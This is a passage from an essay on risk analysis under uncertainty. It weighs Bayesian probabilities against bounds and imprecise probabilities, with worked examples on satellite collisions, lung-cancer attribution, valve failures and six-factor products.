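Balch and colleagues generalise the satellite problem. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution for an unknown quantity, provided the distribution is continuous and has no infinitely high peaks. Write θ for the true value and Bel(A) for the probability that the method gives to the statement that θ is in the set A. Choose any α and p between 0 and 1, however close α is to 0 and p to 1. Then there is a set A that does not contain θ, and for which

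Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

Here Pr refers to repeated draws of the data. In other words, some false statement will nearly always receive a high probability.

Weighing a parcel shows how the proof works. The parcel's true weight is 10 kg, the scale's error has a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the analyst starts from a flat prior. After any reading, the analyst's distribution for the weight is a normal curve with a peak density of 0.4 per kilogram. The range from 9.94 to 10.06 kg is 0.12 kg wide, so its probability is at most 0.12 × 0.4, or about 5%. Whatever the reading, the analyst therefore assigns at least 95% probability to the false statement that the weight lies outside that range.

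Nobody would be interested in that statement without already knowing the weight. The theorem proves that false statements of this kind exist, but not that any of them matter. Balch and colleagues accept this, and tell analysts to check case by case. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) also grants that their existence alone may not be a serious concern. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) calls the result trivial in one sense, because "θ is not exactly its true value" is always false and always receives a probability of 1. But it says the problem also affects statements that are neither extreme nor very broad.

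Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, looked for cases where false confidence matters in practice. The effect was mild for a single normal average and shrank as data accumulated, but it was much worse for products and ratios of unknown quantities. In one example, the true ratio was 10 and the analyst had a hundred observations of each quantity. In more than 80% of simulated datasets, the analyst's distribution gave no more than 5% probability to the range from 6 to 14. The denominator was so close to zero that the analyst could hardly tell the difference from the data, yet the calculation still produced a confident, wrong answer about the ratio. This result is more worrying than the theorem itself because risk models are full of products and ratios.

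The theorem is also weak support for bounds in general. A method can avoid false confidence altogether only by dropping the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, but Balch and colleagues stress that this is not enough. A range only slightly wider than a single probability could be almost as misleading. They propose a stricter test, which a method passes if it assigns a belief of 1 − α or more to a false statement at most a fraction α of the time. A p-box that an analyst has drawn from guesswork is not guaranteed to pass this test.

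### Right about most encounters, wrong about every collision

Balch and colleagues go too far when they conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". If the true positions of passing objects are spread evenly, as the flat prior assumes, then about five in a thousand encounters in which S is 10R and the best estimate is a direct hit will end in collision. The correct figure for the group is therefore 0.5%, even though the operator was 99.5% confident of safety in all five collisions. The theorem concerns how the method performs when the truth is a collision, while a Bayesian asks how likely a collision is given the data.

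A Bayesian also doesn't have to ignore a probability of 0.5%. If a collision costs a thousand times as much as moving the satellite, the operator should move it whenever the probability of collision is above 0.1%. With much worse data, the probability drops below any such threshold, and the operator won't move the satellite even when a collision is coming. Bayesians defend this on the grounds that there would be tens of thousands of harmless encounters for each real collision, and say that the operator should get better tracking data.

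NASA's analysts have argued similarly. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, admit that the probability of collision can give a false sense of safety, but they conclude that an operator deciding whether to move should treat a diluted probability like any other. They assume that no action is necessary unless the data show otherwise. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed replacements don't go beyond theory. NASA and the French and Japanese space agencies still use collision-probability thresholds. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, warn that adding these probabilities together may not predict how many collisions will happen in the long run. My example of a thousand encounters gave the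 right answer only because I assumed that the positions were evenly spread.

Balch and colleagues instead favour drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position and acting whenever the two regions overlap. If the regions extend four standard deviations, the operator will miss at most 0.23% of real collisions, however poor the data. But this rule raises a great many alarms. If each satellite's position has an error of 100 metres in every direction, the regions overlap whenever the estimates are within about 800 metres of each other, although the objects collide only if they come within a few metres. When the regions do overlap, the method usually gives collision a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. These vacuous bounds avoid false confidence but don't help the operator judge how likely a collision is.

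Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame the flat prior rather than probability itself. A prior that is flat over positions favours large distances, because there is more room far away than nearby. If an object is equally likely to be anywhere in a circle of radius 20 metres, the chance that it is within 2 metres of the centre is only 1%. They propose using a confidence distribution instead, which looks like a Bayesian result but is calibrated so that its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. In their example, the satellites are just close enough to collide, but the estimated distance is two and a half times the collision distance and the tracking error is large. The Bayesian calculation assigns about 5% to a collision, while theirs assigns 22%.

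The choice of prior matters. When S is 10R, making the prior flat over distance instead of position raises the highest possible collision probability from 0.5% to 8%. Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, replies that false confidence does not come from choosing the wrong prior and would affect any default one. Both points can be true, because a different prior gives a better answer about collisions, but the theorem guarantees that some other false statement will then receive too much confidence. Cunen and colleagues claim protection from false confidence only for statements about intervals of distance, which are the ones an operator needs.

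### Trying other priors

The most practical Bayesian reply is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors to see whether the conclusion changes. Picard and Vander Wiel (2017), in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions*, show why this is necessary. Los Alamos had dropped a weight on 25 detonators from heights of 45 to 90 cm. The question was whether a drop from 5 cm would set one off less than once in a million times. A scientist supplied rough guesses, such as that half the detonators would go off at about 70 cm and a tenth at about half that height. Picard and Vander Wiel turned the guesses into a prior, combined it with the data, and got a probability of 0.452161 that the detonator was safe. They print all six digits to mock the apparent precision, since more computing could add as many digits as anyone liked.

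The digits are misleading because the answer depends heavily on the guesses. The scientist's figures alone put the one-in-a-million height at 5.3 cm, just above the requirement. If the ratio of the two heights is 2.2 instead of 2, the one-in-a-million height falls to 3.8 cm. Putting a further distribution on each guess would not solve the problem, because the result would still be one precise number. Picard and Vander Wiel instead define a set of priors that fit what the scientist said and look for the highest and lowest probabilities it gives.

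At this point the Bayesian has a credal set, and the highest and lowest results are upper and lower probabilities. Picard and Vander Wiel say the two approaches differ little in practice. The remaining disagreement, between Lindley and Walley, is over whether a single correct prior exists.

Ferson and colleagues object that sensitivity studies become unmanageable when many assumptions are in doubt. Trying five distribution shapes for each of six factors takes 15,625 runs, even without varying the dependence between the factors. Sensitivity studies also can't cover every possibility, as the lognormal example showed for correlation. Bounding methods cover all the possibilities at once, but these include many that the analyst finds incredible.

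For the six-factor chain, suppose the four distributions in the table are the only ones the analyst finds credible. If the action threshold is 20%, all four averages fall below it, so the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision, even though the interval from one in a trillion to 1 leaves the decision open. If the threshold is 5%, three averages fall below it and one above, so the analyst must find evidence about shape and dependence, defend a judgement about them, or report that the decision depends on them. The analyst can't honestly report 0.0001 alone because the software assumed independence.

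The analyst still has to decide which priors belong in the set. Picard and Vander Wiel admit that drawing the boundary is subjective and that any boundary will separate nearly identical priors. A distribution that puts all six factors near 1 fits the ranges as well as the other four do, and it gives an average near 1. An analyst who leaves it out is making a judgement that the ranges do not support, though that judgement may be right.

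## The argument that bounds say too little

An analyst who uses a range has to choose its endpoints, and critics ask what justifies them. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a detailed dispute about this in 2004. In *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004) put an upper limit on the share of American lung-cancer deaths that poorly understood pollutants could cause. In the same issue, Greenland (2004) argued in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology* that nobody should use the method as it stood, and the three replied.

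### A limit on unexplained deaths

Risk analysts usually estimate the deaths from each pollutant separately. When the estimates are very uncertain, they can add up to more deaths than actually occurred. Ha-Duong and his co-authors wanted to check the estimates against the total. The number of lung-cancer deaths is well known, about 157,000 a year at the time, and smoking, radon and asbestos account for most of them. Only the remaining deaths can be due to diesel exhaust, nickel, air pollution and everything else.

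An earlier draft by Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan, *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*, attributes between 70% and 95% of lung-cancer deaths to smoking, between 2% and 21% to radon in homes, and between 1% and 5% to asbestos. It puts the share that would occur without exposure to any carcinogen at about 1.4%. From these inputs they concluded that all other pollutants together cause at most 3.2% of lung-cancer deaths, and that analysts should re-examine any higher estimate. They applied this test to a projection of 1,787 cancers a year from diesel exhaust, which passed because it equals about 1.1% of the deaths.

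### Why 0.70?

Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, first questioned the lower limit for smoking, asking whether the three authors were 100% certain that the true share was above 0.70. If they were, were they also certain that it was above 0.75, and why not use that? If they were not, how certain were they, and would 0.67 have been safer? He suspected that they had chosen 0.70 because it is a round number, and pointed out that people who counted in twelves would have picked 8/12 (0.67) or 9/12 (0.75).

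In *Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis*, Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004) answer that a bound is the lowest or highest share that an expert believes a cause could have, not a confidence interval. They made up the worked example to illustrate the method. In their interviews with real experts, they were asking each one to review the bounds at the end and adjust any held with less confidence than the others.

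This tells us what a bound is, but Greenland had also asked how much confidence it carries. If, as the reply puts it, the expert believes that the true share must exceed 0.70, the expert should be certain or nearly certain of that bound. The inputs do not meet that standard. The range for radon is the 95% confidence interval from a National Research Council report, so at least one of the bounds *is* a confidence interval, and the calculation treats it as being as firm as the others. In a conference version, *Bounding Analysis of Lung Cancer Risks Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan had noted that the method gives every item of information equal force, and they suggested asking experts how reliable each one is.

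Cooke (2004), who draws on more than 10,000 expert judgements collected at Delft, complains more broadly that he found many advocates of alternatives to probability unfamiliar with operational definitions, which give a number its meaning by specifying what someone would have to do or observe. This is unfair to Walley, who defines a lower probability as the most a person would pay for a bet. But it applies to a question that asks for "the lowest share you believe possible", because two experts with the same beliefs could answer differently, depending on how remote a possibility each counts.

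### What the 3.2% depends on

Greenland also objected to the mathematics, and here his case is stronger than he showed. The published method sorts deaths by which causes might be responsible for them. The lower limit for smoking is the share of deaths for which smoking is the only candidate, and the upper limit is the share for which it is a candidate at all. No death may have more than two candidates. A death with one candidate therefore adds to one lower limit and one upper limit, while a death with two candidates adds to two upper limits. Either way it counts twice, so all the limits together must equal twice the share of deaths that have a cause:

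(0.70 + 0.02 + 0.01) + (0.95 + 0.21 + 0.05) + limits for other causes = 2 × 0.9861

The known limits add up to 1.94 and the right-hand side is 1.972, which leaves 0.032. The method assigns all 0.032 to the upper limit for other causes, because it picks the solution that leaves the causes of the deaths as open as possible.

This calculation treats 0.70 and 0.95 as exact shares, so greater uncertainty about an input can tighten the bound on the output, which should never happen. If the analyst becomes less sure about radon and raises the top of its range from 21% to 24%, the limit for other causes falls from 3.2% to 0.2%.

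The 3.2% also does not follow from the ranges if we read them in the ordinary way. If smoking causes 72% of the deaths, radon 3% and asbestos 2%, and 1.4% are spontaneous, every figure is within its range, but other causes account for the remaining 21.6%.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule against three candidates. Greenland complained that the only justification for this rule was a lack of information about such interactions, and that the article gave no clue whether the result was sensitive to it. It is extremely sensitive. If a death that might be due to smoking or radon might also be due to diesel exhaust, the limit for other causes rises to 25.6%, eight times the published figure. This is simply what remains after subtracting the three lower limits and the spontaneous deaths:

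1 − 0.0139 − 0.70 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.256

Greenland was also right to question the assumption that smokers are no more likely than anyone else to be exposed to radon or asbestos. The estimate of how many people had no exposure, and hence of how many deaths were spontaneous, relies on it. Without any assumption about dependence, Fréchet bounds on the unexposed share run from 0 to 50%. The published limit would be 6.0% if everyone had some exposure and 2.0% if 38% of people had none. Above 38%, the inputs are inconsistent and the method has no solution.

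One of his objections rests on a misreading. He thought the draft used a uniform distribution, because it cites Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Its uninformative case is explicitly the family of all distributions, although citing Laplace for this was bound to confuse people.

In their reply, Casman and colleagues report that they no longer need to exclude interactions among three or more causes. Their new rule apparently assigns the remaining causes whatever is left after subtracting the lower limits for the known causes, as above. They do not say how this affects the 3.2%. The original limit was informative but unsound. With the corrected limit, almost any estimate would pass the plausibility test, since diesel exhaust could be blamed for 40,000 deaths a year without exceeding it.

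### Would a full probabilistic analysis have been better?

Greenland recommended giving every unknown quantity a probability distribution, arguing that a sound bounding analysis takes at least as much work. Casman and colleagues said that he had missed the point, because they intended their method only for causes with too few data for a standard analysis. In those cases, they said, it is impossible to specify a joint prior for all the unknowns.

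An analyst can always write down a prior, though it may have little evidence behind it. Suppose the analyst gives smoking, radon and asbestos independent uniform distributions over their ranges, attributes each death to one cause, and discards any combination that exceeds the total. This removes about 44% of the combinations, so the authors were right to worry about estimates that add up to too much, but a probabilistic analysis can impose the same check. In the remaining combinations, the share for other causes has a median of 7.3% and a 77% chance of exceeding 3.2%.

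The same calculation can test Greenland's claim that bounds are oversensitive to their endpoints. He compared a bounding analysis to a prior that puts half its probability at each end of the range, so a small change in either end has a large effect. The table shows the share left for other causes when each figure he mentioned is used as the lower limit for smoking.

| Lower limit for smoking | Published method | Subtracting the lower limits | Uniform distributions: median | Uniform distributions: 95th percentile |
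|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 6.2% | 28.6% | 8.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.70 | 3.2% | 25.6% | 7.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.75 | No solution | 20.6% | 5.5% | 14.6% |

The claim is clearly correct for the published method. Lowering the input from 0.70 to 0.67 nearly doubles the answer, and at 0.75 the inputs contradict one another. Simple subtraction is much less sensitive. The same change moves its limit by three percentage points, which is more than the median (1.3) or the 95th percentile (2.4) moves, but less than either in proportion to the answer. The comparison with a two-point prior is also misleading, because an interval doesn't assign probabilities to any values. A bound has to move when its endpoint moves, because it describes the most extreme case the inputs allow. The median is steadier partly because the analyst has fixed the shape of the distribution, and a different shape would move it too.

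Greenland suggested asking many experts for their bounds and using the spread of answers to draw the tails of the prior. He said that with a single very confident expert, this reduces to a uniform distribution between the bounds. That shape would be hard for him to defend, because earlier in the same commentary he had called uniform distributions almost never plausible in epidemiology.

The better argument for a full analysis is that the range for smoking, 70% to 95%, omits much of what the authors knew. Their draft cites an official estimate of 83%, including passive smoking, and a survey in which 97% of the lung-cancer specialists who responded agreed that tobacco caused at least 80% of cases. If the official estimate is right, other causes can account for at most 12.6% of the deaths, about half of the 26% that the range allows. A distribution centred near 83% would show that 26% is very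 unlikely, and the analyst would have some evidence for its shape.

The argument from effort is weaker. Subtraction needs four numbers, whereas the full analysis needs a distribution for each cause and an account of how the causes interact. The number of pairs that might interact grows from six with four causes to forty-five with ten. Greenland himself thought the evidence on such interactions was usually too poor to show even their direction. He was right that a *credible* lower limit for smoking still requires studying the biases in the underlying data, but so does the full analysis.

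Casman and colleagues conceded that expert judgement is no substitute for proper research and that their experts might be overconfident. Greenland conceded that it is an open question whether anyone can reason soundly without full probability distributions, and encouraged Casman and colleagues to repair the method.

### Two exact numbers instead of one

Greenland's question about 0.70 is a version of a general objection to imprecise probabilities. If the evidence is too weak to support a probability of exactly 0.35, it is also too weak to support a lower probability of exactly 0.2 and an upper probability of exactly 0.6. The analyst could give a range for each endpoint, but those ranges would have exact endpoints too, and so on without end.

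How much this matters depends on what the endpoints are for. Two people who say that smoking causes at least 67% and at least 70% of lung-cancer deaths are both right if the true figure is 83%, but if they say exactly 80% and exactly 83%, at least one of them must be wrong. An analyst who is unsure where to put a bound can move it outwards to make a weaker claim, which isn't possible with a single number. Doing so makes the bounds wider, however, which is what critics objected to in the first place.

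The objection is more serious when the endpoints describe a person's state of mind. If someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays one euro, why not 31? A defender can say that the person has agreed to buy at 30 and has not yet decided about 31. That stops the regress, but the interval then records only the commitments made so far, not exactly how uncertain the person is.

Bayesians have a version of the same problem. Holmes (2019), in *On “Encouters with Imprecise Probabilities” by Jim Berger*, says that all probability statements are imprecise and that he has never believed any coin to be exactly fair. He quotes de Finetti, who held that any opinion is only vaguely acceptable and that we should check what happens when it changes slightly. Holmes imagines giving rain a probability of 0.4 when his real figure is 0.3649 and many more digits. He would worry only if the best action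 changed within the range he considers reasonable, say from 0.3 to 0.5.

That test applies equally to endpoints, whose exact position matters only if a small shift would move them across the action threshold. The regress objection therefore shows that intervals don't eliminate arbitrary precision, but not that a single number is any less arbitrary. In the six-factor chain, the choice of shape and dependence changed the average by a factor of more than 1,400, far more than any small disagreement about the endpoints would.

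### Why one event needs only an average

A Bayesian who feels unsure about a probability can put a distribution over it. Suppose a factory installs a valve without knowing which of two suppliers made it. Valves from the good supplier have a 1% chance of failing within a year, and valves from the bad one a 19% chance. The manager thinks the suppliers equally likely. By the law of total probability, the chance that this valve fails is

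0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.10

In general, if f describes the person's uncertainty about the chance p, then

P(event) = ∫ p f(p) dp = mean of p

The spread of p no longer appears in the calculation, so a second manager, who knows that every valve has a 10% chance of failing, should make the same decision about one valve. If a failure costs 20 times as much as a replacement, and replacing the valve prevents the failure, both managers should replace it, because 10% is above the 5% threshold. On this argument, giving a range around the 10% would not change the decision.

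The argument relies on a distinction between chance and probability, which Singpurwalla (2008) explains in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*. A chance is an objective feature of the valves, which we could estimate from the failures of many of them. A probability is a personal betting rate, which can change as the person learns more. De Finetti connected the two by treating a probability as a bet about an unknown chance. The first manager is uncertain about the chance but can still have one definite probability for the failure.

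The spread matters when several events share the same unknown chance. Suppose the factory installs ten valves, all from one supplier. Both managers expect one failure on average. The manager who knows that the chance is 10% gives a probability of 35% to no failures and 0.16% to five or more. The manager who doesn't know the supplier gives 51% to no failures and 1.3%, eight times as much, to five or more. This difference matters if the factory can survive four failures but not five, although it wouldn't if each failure simply added the same cost.

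The spread also determines what research is worth. If replacing a valve costs 1, a failure costs 20. Without further information, both managers replace the valve and pay 1. If a test could identify the supplier, the first manager would keep a good valve, with an expected loss of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and replace a bad one at a cost of 1. The average is 0.6, so the test is worth up to 0.4 to the first manager. It is worth nothing to the manager who already knows that the chance is 10%.

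The two managers also learn differently, like the two people drawing from the urn. If one valve fails, the manager who doesn't know the supplier raises the probability for the next valve from 10% to 18%, while the other keeps it at 10%.

Defenders of bounds object to the manager's earlier assumption that the suppliers are equally likely. Averaging requires a precise distribution over p, and they deny that the evidence always supports one. If the manager has no idea how likely the bad supplier is, the average could be anything from 1% to 19%, and the law of total probability doesn't narrow that range. But the manager doesn't need an exact figure. The average exceeds the 5% threshold whenever the bad supplier is more than about 22% likely, so a judgment that it is at least 25% likely is enough to settle the decision.

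Filling the gap with a uniform distribution would bring back the problem of choosing a scale. Holmes notes that a uniform distribution over a probability p is not uniform over its log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). He calls this a small issue, and it is small in his example of a chance of rain between 75% and 80%. The average chance is 77.5% if the distribution is uniform over the probability and 77.6% if it is uniform over the log-odds. But if p lies between 0.01% and 10%, the two averages are 5.0% and 1.5%. The averaging argument is correct for anyone who already has a distribution over p, but it doesn't show which distribution to use.

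### Whether the fault lies in the probability or in the expert

Lindley thought that everyone does have such a distribution, or would after enough thought. He replied to Walley that a pair of numbers is meant to show how precise a probability is, but that probability already contains a measure of its own precision. For example, the valve manager's distribution over the two suppliers determines how far one failure will move the 10%.

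*What are imprecise probabilities good for*, a set of slides for a round-table discussion, quotes this remark and answers that the variance of a single distribution doesn't separate lack of information from variability. This is true of a distribution for the number of failures, but a model like the manager's does separate them, because it has one distribution for the unknown chance and another for failures given that chance. The remaining disagreement is over whether the distribution for the chance has any basis, which Lindley's remark about precision doesn't address.

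O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) instead attribute the imprecision to the expert's statements, and they use a Bayesian method to quantify it. They argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that the Sandia test problems are unrepresentative of what one can realistically get from an expert. In the lung-cancer example, an analyst who took this view would ask for the lowest and highest shares for smoking, but also whether 72% would surprise the expert and whether the true figure is more likely to be above or below 83%. Each answer would rule out some distributions, and the analyst would treat the remaining vagueness as error in measuring the expert's opinion.

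Follow-up questions would have helped there, because the specialists knew much more than the range conveyed. But the approach assumes that the expert has an opinion precise enough to measure. If the expert's answers settle down under repeated questioning, that gives some support to O'Hagan and Oakley, but if they keep changing with the wording, Walley can say that there was never a single distribution to find. Greenland's doubts about experts apply to both positions, since he had often seen epidemiologists misread non-significant results as evidence of no effect. An expert who makes that mistake could give steady answers and still be wrong, whether the analyst asks for a distribution or a range.

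## What information narrows a bound, and what published assessments found

Further questions to an expert, measurements, physical limits and knowledge of how the inputs are related can all narrow a range, though some facts help far more than others. For example, the fraction of the spill that reaches the river lies between 0.01 and 1. If the analyst knows only that range, the fraction could exceed 0.5 never, always, or any proportion of the time in between.

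### What one more fact is worth

If the analyst learns that the median fraction is 0.1, at least half of all spills are at or below 0.1, so the chance of exceeding 0.5 is at most 50%. Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, gives formulas for this and other common situations. If the analyst instead knows that the mean is 0.1, the limit for any value x above the mean is

P(X > x) ≤ (mean − min) / (x − min)

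At x = 0.5 this is 0.09 / 0.49, or 18%. If the fraction exceeded 0.5 more often than that, the average would be above 0.1 even if every other spill were at 0.01. Adding a standard deviation s gives a much tighter limit for values well above the mean:

P(X > x) ≤ s² / (s² + (x − mean)²)

With a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of exceeding 0.5 is at most 1.5%.

The analyst can also use knowledge of the distribution's shape without specifying the distribution. They suspected that small fractions are more common than large ones, or more precisely, that the probability density never rises between 0.01 and 1. Under this constraint, the uniform distribution gives the highest chance of exceeding 0.5, which is 50.5%. If the mean is also 0.1, the limit is 9%, half the 18% limit without the shape constraint.

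| Known besides the range | Chance of exceeding 0.5 | Average fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 100% | 0.01 to 1 |
| Density never rises | 0 to 50.5% | 0.01 to 0.505 |
| Median 0.1 | 0 to 50% | 0.055 to 0.55 |
| Mean 0.1 | 0 to 18% | 0.1 |
| Mean 0.1, median 0.1 | 0 to 11% | 0.1 |
| Mean 0.1, density never rises | 0 to 9% | 0.1 |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.05 | 0 to 1.5% | 0.1 |

The lower limit is 0 in every row, because none of these facts shows that a fraction above 0.5 ever occurs.

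The row with both a mean and a median shows that using two facts jointly can give a tighter limit than combining the limits each gives separately. Iskandar's general method for combining facts is to overlay their p-boxes and keep the tighter limit at each point. Here that would give 18%, the limit from the mean alone. But the median requires at least half the spills to be at 0.1 or above. Those spills account for some of the average, which lowers the best possible limit to 11%. He has a separate formula for this pair, but notes that such formulas are generally hard to derive.

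A mean is also harder to learn than the table suggests. Suppose one spill in eleven sends everything into the river and the rest send 1%. The true mean is 0.1, but ten recorded spills have a 39% chance of including none of the bad ones. The analyst would then estimate the mean as 0.01 and get a narrow but incorrect bound.

### Six known means and an unknown relationship

Now suppose that each factor in the six-factor chain has a mean of exactly 0.1. If the factors are independent, their means multiply, so the expected product is

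0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶

This holds whatever the shapes of the six distributions.

Without independence, the analyst has to consider every way the factors could be related. This is easier than it sounds. If you hold five factors fixed, the product is proportional to the sixth. You can therefore replace any value of a factor with a gamble between 0.01 and 1 that has the same average, and neither the factor's mean nor the expected product will change. So it is enough to consider factors that are always either 0.01 or 1. To have a mean of 0.1, each must equal 1 with probability

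(0.1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 1/11

If K of the factors equal 1, the product is 10⁻¹² × 100ᴷ. The average of K is 6/11 however the factors are related. Since 100ᴷ climbs ever more steeply, the expected product is highest when K is always 0 or 6, and lowest when K stays as close to its average as it can, at 0 or 1:

highest = (1/11) × 1 + (10/11) × 10⁻¹² = 0.09

lowest = (6/11) × 10⁻¹⁰ + (5/11) × 10⁻¹² = 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹

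In the first case all six factors are high together, one time in eleven. In the second, no two are ever high at once.

The six means alone therefore narrow the expected product from twelve orders of magnitude to about nine. Independence alone doesn't narrow it at all, because all six factors could still be fixed at 0.01 or all fixed at 1. Knowing both the means and that the factors are independent gives the analyst a single number. Knowing the dependence helps more here than knowing the exact shape of every distribution, which might not have narrowed the range at all, since each factor has the same two-value distribution in the highest and lowest cases.

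That is not true of every distribution shape. If each factor were uniform between 0.01 and 0.19, the expected product could not exceed about 0.000007, even if all six factors were always equal. Dependence matters most when factors are usually low and occasionally very high, because the expected product then depends on whether the high values occur together.

Knowing only the sign of the dependence can help. If the factors are positively dependent, meaning they are jointly high at least as often as they would be under independence, the expected product is at least 10⁻⁶, but its upper limit is still 0.09. If they are negatively dependent, meaning they are jointly high no more often than under independence, the upper limit drops to 10⁻⁶, which rules out every alarming answer. Checking the factors in pairs does not establish either condition, because six factors can be independent in pairs and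 still be dependent as a group.

With no assumption about dependence, the probability that the pump and its alarm both fail was between 0 and 0.25. A shared power supply suggests positive dependence, which raises the lower limit to 0.02 but leaves the upper limit unchanged. Shared causes are the kind of dependence engineers most often have reason to suspect, but knowing about them doesn't lower the worst case.

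The single answer of 10⁻⁶ also requires exact means. If the analyst knows only that each mean is between 0.05 and 0.2, the expected product under independence could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, a 4,096-fold range. That is still far narrower than the range for exact means and unknown dependence. Independence also lowers the upper bound on the chance of a large risk. With exact means, the product could be 1% or more 20% of the time if dependence is unknown, but at most 0.01% of the time under independence.

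### Pinching an input to see what it is worth

Analysts can check in advance which missing fact would narrow a result most. They replace one uncertain input with a single value, or a p-box with a single distribution, and run the calculation again. This is called pinching, and the usual measure of its effect is

reduction = 1 − (width after pinching / width before)

In the original six-factor chain, where the analyst knows only the ranges, pinching one factor to 0.1 changes the bounds on the product from [10⁻¹², 1] to [10⁻¹¹, 0.1], which reduces their width by 90%. Pinching it to 0.01 reduces the width by 99%, but pinching it to 1 gives [10⁻¹⁰, 1], which is almost as wide as before. On a logarithmic scale, all three choices remove two of the twelve orders of magnitude. A reported reduction therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the scale and the pinched value, and ideally tries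 several values.

An analyst can also pinch an assumption about dependence. In the chain with known means, fixing one factor at exactly 0.1 narrows the expected product to between 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.009, a range of about 7.3 orders of magnitude instead of 9.2. Replacing unknown dependence with independence narrows it to a single value. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore find out whether the factors share causes before studying any one of them more closely.

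A large reduction in width may not settle a decision. If the action threshold is 5%, pinching a factor to 0.1 removes 90% of the width but leaves an upper limit of 10%, which is still above the threshold. Pinching also doesn't show how much the research is worth. The valve manager could calculate that a test was worth up to 0.4 because she had a probability for each result. An analyst with only a range can work out how each finding would change the bounds, but not how likely each finding is. Bayesians have an advantage here if their probabilities are well founded.

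### Bounds held with different degrees of confidence

Greenland's question about why the lower limit for smoking should be 0.70 rather than 0.67 assumes that an analyst must choose one bound. In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau (1989) lets a person give several nested intervals, each with its own confidence weight. Someone who puts a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 would presumably be more confident that it is between 0.55 and 0.85, and less confident that it is between 0.65 and 0.75.

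For Nau, a lower probability of p with weight c means that the person will bet on the event at price p and risk losing up to a fraction c of a fixed total stake. In his example, the lower probabilities 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55 have weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the person bets more as the odds improve. With a total stake of €100, the person would risk €50 at the first price to win about €27, €80 at the second to win about €53, and the whole €100 at the third to win about €82.

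This gives the operational meaning that Cooke found missing from many alternatives to probability. It also explains why a nest of intervals isn't a probability distribution over the probability. A weight of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80% probability that the true probability is above 0.6, so the law of total probability can't be used to average the nest into one number.

The weights are also exact numbers, which seems to restart the regress about endpoints. Nau replies that each step, from single probabilities to intervals and then to weighted intervals, lets the model describe new kinds of behaviour, but that it isn't obvious what a further layer would add. I think that is a good reason to stop at weighted intervals, though a weight of 0.8 is still no less arbitrary than a lower limit of 0.70.

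The extra layer can affect a decision. Nau gives a problem with three possible states of the world and six options, in which the person gives wide intervals at full weight and narrower ones at half weight. The narrower intervals leave the choice between two options undecided. For example, if the states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the second option has an expected payoff of 1.3 and the third has 1.1, but at 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59 the third is slightly ahead. Nau then adds the person's best guesses at a weight of only 0.1. The guesses slightly contradict each other, which the method allows, and they put the second option ahead. With plain intervals, the person would have had to ignore these guesses or treat them as being as firm as the other judgments.

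In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) drops the numerical weights and keeps only their order. He replaces the single credal set with a series of nested sets, and a person is more confident of a claim that holds throughout a larger set. He compares the series to a scientific community, with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A claim that only the innermost group accepts unanimously has less support than one that everybody accepts. People may give the same probability of 1/2 to drawing red from either of the two urns, but that judgement holds throughout a much larger set for the urn known to be half red than for the one with unknown contents.

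Which set to use depends on the stakes. On Hill's principle, the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence a belief needs before it can influence the decision. An analyst of the six-factor chain might be sure that each factor lies between 0.01 and 1, fairly confident that it lies between 0.03 and 0.3, and inclined to think that it lies between 0.07 and 0.15. The corresponding bounds on the product are:

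| Range for each factor | Bounds on the product |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 | 10⁻¹² to 1 |
| 0.03 to 0.3 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0007 |
| 0.07 to 0.15 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.000011 |

If the action threshold is 1%, the second and third rows settle the decision but the first does not. Reporting all three rows is much more useful than reporting only the first, and it lets the analyst include a judgement that Lindley would have wanted. People can still disagree about how much confidence the decision requires.

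Confidence also falls when ranges are combined, as it did with the 95% intervals. If the middle range is a 90% confidence interval for each factor, all six intervals contain the true values 53% of the time, even if their errors are independent. An analyst who is fairly confident of each factor therefore shouldn't claim the same confidence in the second row.

### Bounds and precise results in three assessments

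Few published assessments carry both p-boxes and precise distributions through the same model. Iskandar's 2021 paper does, using a model that Hengjin Dong and Martin Buxton developed in 2006 to assess whether computer-assisted knee replacement was worth its cost to the British health service, before any trial data existed. Iskandar rebuilt the model, which follows patients month by month for ten years, and treated seven inputs as uncertain: six probabilities of moving between states of health, and the effectiveness of the new technique. The outcome was the net monetary benefit, which values each extra year of healthy life at £30,000 and subtracts the extra cost.

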